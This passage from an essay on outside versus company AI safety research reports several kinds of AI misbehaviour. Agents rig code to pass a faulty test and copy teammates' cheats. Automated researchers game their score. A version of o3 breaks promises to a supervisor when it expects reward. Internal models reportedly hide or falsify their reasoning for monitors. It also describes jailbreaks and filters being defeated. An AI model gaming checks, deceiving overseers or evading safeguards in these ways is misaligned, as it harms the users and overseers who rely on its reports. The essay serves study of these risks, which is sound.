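| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.94 |

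Choosing by success rate was slightly worse than choosing at random for two attacks, but far better for four. Success rates therefore seem to be a rough guide to what defenders need, and a leaderboard of attacks can easily rank the wrong ones highest.

The role-play result also casts doubt on the view that researchers have nothing more to gain from familiar attacks. So does FAR.AI's 2026 test, which broke two leading products mostly with publicly known techniques. But neither result shows that the next variation on role-play would be useful. Researchers could check this with the Shapley value, which is low for an attack that repeats what the others already cover.

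In principle, someone could work out each sector's contribution by adding up the measure's values for the attacks that sector invented. But the result would depend on the defence, and companies keep much of their safety training private. A company could work out which outside attacks had improved its own product, but none appears to have published the results.

### Twelve defences that did not hold

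Papers about defences raise the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and defeated all of them. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against the most resistant filter.

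The creators had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against standard attack programs with small computing budgets. A real attacker can study a defence and then look for a way round it. Nasr and colleagues did this using gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure these had not just fooled the automatic scoring.

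In a selection of cases used to compare people with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favours people, because it counts the whole crowd as one attacker. It is still good evidence that a defence can withstand an automated test and still be easy for a determined person to break.

Nasr and colleagues chose their attack for each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results don't show how well a complete product with several safeguards and account monitoring would resist attacks. They also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But in a paper count, the creators of these defences would get credit for about a dozen contributions, while Nasr and colleagues would get credit for only one for showing that the defences don't work.

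That one paper is also hard to assign to a sector. Nine of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and two at universities, Northeastern and ETH Zurich. Two worked at HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming contests, and one at a start-up called AI Sequrity Company. Sander Schulhoff, one of the two at HackAPrompt, also listed MATS, a research training programme, as an affiliation.

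| Rule | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| First author | OpenAI, and so frontier developers |
| Fractional counting | Frontier developers 64%, other companies 18%, universities 14%, nonprofits 4% |
| Any author | All four of these sectors, in full |

According to the paper's list of contributions, researchers at the three developers ran the automated attacks, and Schulhoff and his HackAPrompt colleague Michael Ilie organised the contest. The two had proposed it with Tramèr, of ETH Zurich, who also helped write the first draft. The contestants, whose attacks worked in every case, are not authors, so they get no credit under any of the rules.

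Researchers' employers are also a poor guide to where the ideas came from. Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on the suffix search paper while at Google DeepMind. By October 2025, Carlini was at Anthropic and Nasr was at OpenAI, but they were working with Tramèr on much the same problem as in a paper the three had helped write in 2023.

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff goes further than Rando and calls attack research "almost entirely useless" outside the companies that build the models, because everyone already knows that every model can be broken. He sells red-teaming courses and services, so he is not a neutral judge of others in the business. His own paper is a counterexample, because many of the 12 defences looked sound until somebody attacked them properly. It is the kind of attack paper that Rando wants conferences to accept. The criticism is much more convincing for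 new attacks on models that nobody believes to be robust.

### Contributions that leave no paper

Paper counts leave out the people university groups train and the warnings those groups give privately. Zou and colleagues told four companies about suffix search before publishing it, and the counts don't include any fixes that followed. Counts also give too little weight to shared tools, because a benchmark counts as one paper, just as a minor variation on role-play does. Nasr and colleagues used requests from the HarmBench benchmark to test defences against jailbreaks, and Zhou and colleagues drew their attacks from another benchmark, JailbreakBench.

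Paper counts probably omit more of the work done by companies and government testers, because most of that work is finding and fixing flaws. Two company posts from 12 September 2025 describe some of this work, which is rarely made public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes several months in which AISI attacked the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules, or train its classifiers further.

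AISI could do this because OpenAI let it see unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this access. A university group with an ordinary account might never have found them. OpenAI says that by the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one.

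The American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The discovery was reported in a few paragraphs of a company's blog, though an academic could have written a whole paper about a similar one.

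Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that government testers developed against the company's classifiers. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks, the kind of deeper repair that Rando says patches fail to provide. This one report may have done more to protect users than dozens of papers. It is also hard to credit to one sector, since government staff found the weakness and company staff fixed it.

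Both companies chose these examples themselves, and neither gave success rates from before and after the repairs. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biology safeguards, but doesn't say how many flaws that testing found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AISI's dozen or so reports led to most of OpenAI's repairs in those months or only a small share.

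## Does the same pattern hold for other alignment research?

Outsiders kept producing useful jailbreak research after the main targets became the products of a few companies. Universities and nonprofits may not do as well in the rest of alignment research, the wider effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because jailbreak research had several advantages. Anyone with an API account could query the target, and an open model could stand in for it when researchers needed to see a model's internals. Another model could score the results cheaply, and most studies needed little computing power.

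Other fields may lack some of these advantages. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager reviewed earlier papers and interviewed researchers. They found that lack of access often limits research, but that the access researchers need varies greatly by field. The table compares jailbreak research with four other areas. The ratings are judgements based mainly on the studies discussed below.

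| Area | Can anyone query the target? | Can an open model stand in? | Are results cheap to check? | Is the computing affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Interpretability | No, an API hides the internals | Yes, for general questions | Sometimes | Yes, on small models |
| Learning from human feedback | Only after training | Yes | Seldom | Only on a small scale |
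| How training produces bad behaviour | Only after training | Partly | Often | Only on a small scale |
| Agents' conduct | Yes, if the model is on sale | Partly | Yes, for tasks with a clear rule | Usually |

### Interpretability

An API doesn't reveal a model's internals, so most outsiders who study interpretability work on open models, with good results. Some of this research examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity common to models that had become misaligned through different training data. Strengthening the pattern brought out the bad behaviour, and removing it suppressed the behaviour. Checking in this way that a pattern affects behaviour takes fairly few resources.

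Researchers can't learn what happened inside a particular commercial model by studying an open one, though. Outsiders can invent the techniques, but only Anthropic could run the research behind two findings about its own models during reinforcement learning, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. This happened even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal for the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

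### Learning from human feedback

In the count by Delaney and colleagues, companies published more safety papers on human feedback than on any other subject. The basic method, training a model on people's comparisons of different answers, is public and works on small open models. The data are the main expense. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. At an assumed ten cents each, those would cost more than $140,000. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for its open model Tülu 3. A well-funded nonprofit can therefore work at this scale, but few university groups could.

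The results of human feedback research are also hard to check. Researchers have to decide whether a model that pleases its raters serves people better, including on questions where the raters are wrong, whereas a jailbreaker only needs to know whether the model complied.

The companies have far more staff for this work. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical safety research every year, loosely estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff worked on it in 2025, mostly in the companies' own training teams. Arb counts anyone who adjusts a model's outputs to improve its behaviour, so the figure includes a lot of ordinary product development.

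Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what the companies publish, and no reliable figure exists for how much of it concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers, which Google's Gemini classified by title. The share on safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. But the count gives a short blog post the same weight as a long paper, and it seems to miss a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Anthropic's share may also have fallen because its product teams started posting more. The trends are weak evidence of how any of the three companies divides its researchers' time.

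### How training produces bad behaviour

This is probably the hardest of the four areas for outsiders, because they want to study a company's training run but can usually see only the finished model.

During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants.

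To measure it, they changed what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another copy got documents with the preferences swapped. They then compared how often the two copies used the style:

gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

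A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the leadership.

The team also tested a more serious conflict, between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

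That comparison required checkpoints from different stages of the same training run. For the coding-style tests, the team used four checkpoints and made 36 altered copies of each, or 144 in all. It trained each copy on about 20 million tokens, a small amount by industry standards, but no university could have bought the checkpoints. Evgenia Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did most of the training and the engineering to support it.

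Even with a partner inside OpenAI, the team studied only one training run, of a model the company had released more than a year earlier. The checkpoints had not been through safety training, so the results don't show how the finished o3 behaved.

Outsiders could have done part of this work alone. The team first tested its method on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using a commercial fine-tuning service. It also tested two open models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86 on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Outsiders can therefore show that such training can produce reward-seeking, but these results differ too much for either model to be a good guide to how much reward-seeking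 a company's own training produced.

Research on emergent misalignment divides in a similar way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes experiments that produced it in models with only half a billion parameters, and others that used reinforcement learning to produce it in open models. Anthropic researchers showed that it can arise in a production training pipeline with real coding tasks.

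A company can also try to predict the effects of its own training runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the start-up Reflection AI forecast which behaviours would spread as it trained its open-weight Beam model. With each batch of training, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight rises in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is how far above average those attempts score. On this scale, a behaviour found in 10% of attempts gains weight ten times as fast as an equally rewarded one found in 1%. For its forecast, Reflection AI had the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the reward function, and a run from which to estimate the speed of learning.

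Some developers publish their checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026) released 386 saved states of an experimental kind of language model, along with the code and the order of the training data, and anyone can resume training from any of them. These checkpoints are very useful for studying how ordinary training shapes a model, but they are a poor substitute for checkpoints from the reinforcement learning used to train commercial agents.

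More partnerships like the one between Apollo Research and OpenAI would help, but academics can't count on them. Maganur and Kejriwal studied three neighbouring fields of computer science and found that papers by mixed academic and company teams were much rarer than chance would predict in all three. Only human–computer interaction showed limited signs of a rise.

### Tests of agents' conduct

Outsiders are much better placed to study how AI agents behave when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid was the only author, and the school funded the research. The experiments used ordinary API access for five OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, and a single Nvidia L4, a fairly modest GPU, for two small open models.

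Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark that Nicholas Carlini helped create. One of the problem's tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Software could therefore automatically flag any program that passed the faulty test as a likely cheat. A language model that didn't know which experimental condition the code came from checked each flag.

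Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. The models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

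A single researcher paid for the study's 20,111 agents with money from a business school. An "agent" here is one session in which a model submits work, so an agent that works for several rounds is counted again in each. Counting each agent once would bring the total down to about 12,000. Four fifths of the 20,111 used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The API bill isn't in the main text.

Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why the Claude model behaved so well, but ordinary API access gives no way to test that. Vaid could look for an internal cause only in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training a detector on its internal activity. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted), the model scored 0.49 when it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, and Llama-3.1-8B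 is far weaker than the models that did most of the cheating.

This kind of study probably carries less legal risk than jailbreaking, because researchers give the agents ordinary programming tasks and don't try to get past a safeguard. Studying agents at work inside an AI company is much harder. METR needed an invitation to test internal models at four companies. The companies had no editorial control over its public report, but they decided which non-public evidence it could disclose.

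### Models that outsiders cannot query

An API account is most useful when the models on sale resemble the ones that matter most, and in 2026 doubts grew that they did. That August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff used the model heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data, and Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks.

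Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some thought future ones should stay inside the companies. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

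Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. The sources are anonymous, and the article includes no measurements. But if the sources are right, some of the behaviour that most needs study occurs in models that outsiders can't query.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton roughly estimated from a METR chart that the models available to Anthropic's staff were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. For comparison, Chen and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the two scales may not match.

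Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow. Preparing a model for the public takes legal work, filters and extra training, which slow down a company that wants to build the next model quickly. And as progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind. Patel proposes that companies not use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

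That rule would give outsiders time to test each model before it helped build another. However, Patel would accept a public version that refused to help with frontier machine-learning research, to stop foreign competitors from using it for that work. A refusal that broad could easily block alignment research too, because much of it uses the same methods.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Companies also have more researchers and money than outsiders, but AI agents could make some of the research work much cheaper. Chen and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic and one at Berkeley, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten common failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

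Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier results, propose a method and write it up, then train the target model for about half an hour on one H200, a powerful data-centre GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

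A model whose score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The program multiplied the results together, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the score on just one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

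Outsiders can afford this version of the work. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960. Eight hours of a human researcher's time would cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The roughly 150 attempts would also need about 75 hours of GPU time for training, plus more for scoring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers typically offers $1,000 in API credits. That would just cover the agents for one failure. Chen and colleagues have published their code.

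They also ran an experiment that universities and other outsiders can't repeat, even with a larger API budget, because it required an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for this checkpoint. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A result on an early version of a commercial model is much more useful to Anthropic than one on a small open model.

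*Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that giving outsiders the same models as company staff would let them direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards safety. For studying the models themselves, according to the post, it matters more that outsiders can fine-tune them and see their internals. Outsiders who use models for labour will still fall behind if companies use unreleased models as researchers and sell only weaker ones. Chen and colleagues' main experiments did not depend on an unreleased model, because Claude Opus 4.8 was on public sale.

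Agents are also most useful where results are easy to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues warn that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people struggle to judge. Agents could produce convincing work on these questions with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Jailbreak results are easier to judge, and Chen and colleagues name HarmBench among the public benchmarks that made their experiment possible. Agents may therefore lead to more research on subjects that outsiders already find easy.

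### A model for outside work, or an exception

The pattern in jailbreak research holds for a fair amount of other alignment work. Vaid needed much the same things as the team that created PAIR: an API account and a result that software could check. Vaid found a weakness that any company running teams of agents would want to know about. Emergent misalignment became an active research topic within a year, and many of the people Arb Research lists under it work outside AI companies. Outsiders can also supply the idea for a study that only a company can carry out. For example, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research came up with the direction for the o3 study and supervised it.

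But jailbreak research has an advantage over most alignment research. A jailbreak does harm only if somebody outside the company can use the model, so at least some outsiders can nearly always use the models whose jailbreaks matter most. Reward-seeking could do serious harm in a model that never leaves the company, especially if that model helps to train the next one. Outsiders' success in studying jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that they can study such risks without special access.

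Easy access may also draw researchers towards the wrong problems. A student can study jailbreaks with public benchmarks and cheap APIs and expect a result within a term, but may never get the checkpoints needed to study what reinforcement learning did to a commercial model. Surveys of the field can hide this imbalance. Arb Research acknowledges that its own review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write papers.

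It is much less clear that jailbreak research draws people away from those harder problems. Most people who write jailbreak papers could not study a company's training run, so persuading them to switch to that work would achieve little unless companies also shared checkpoints. They could, however, move to testing how agents behave or to interpretability on open models, which require similar skills and no company's permission.
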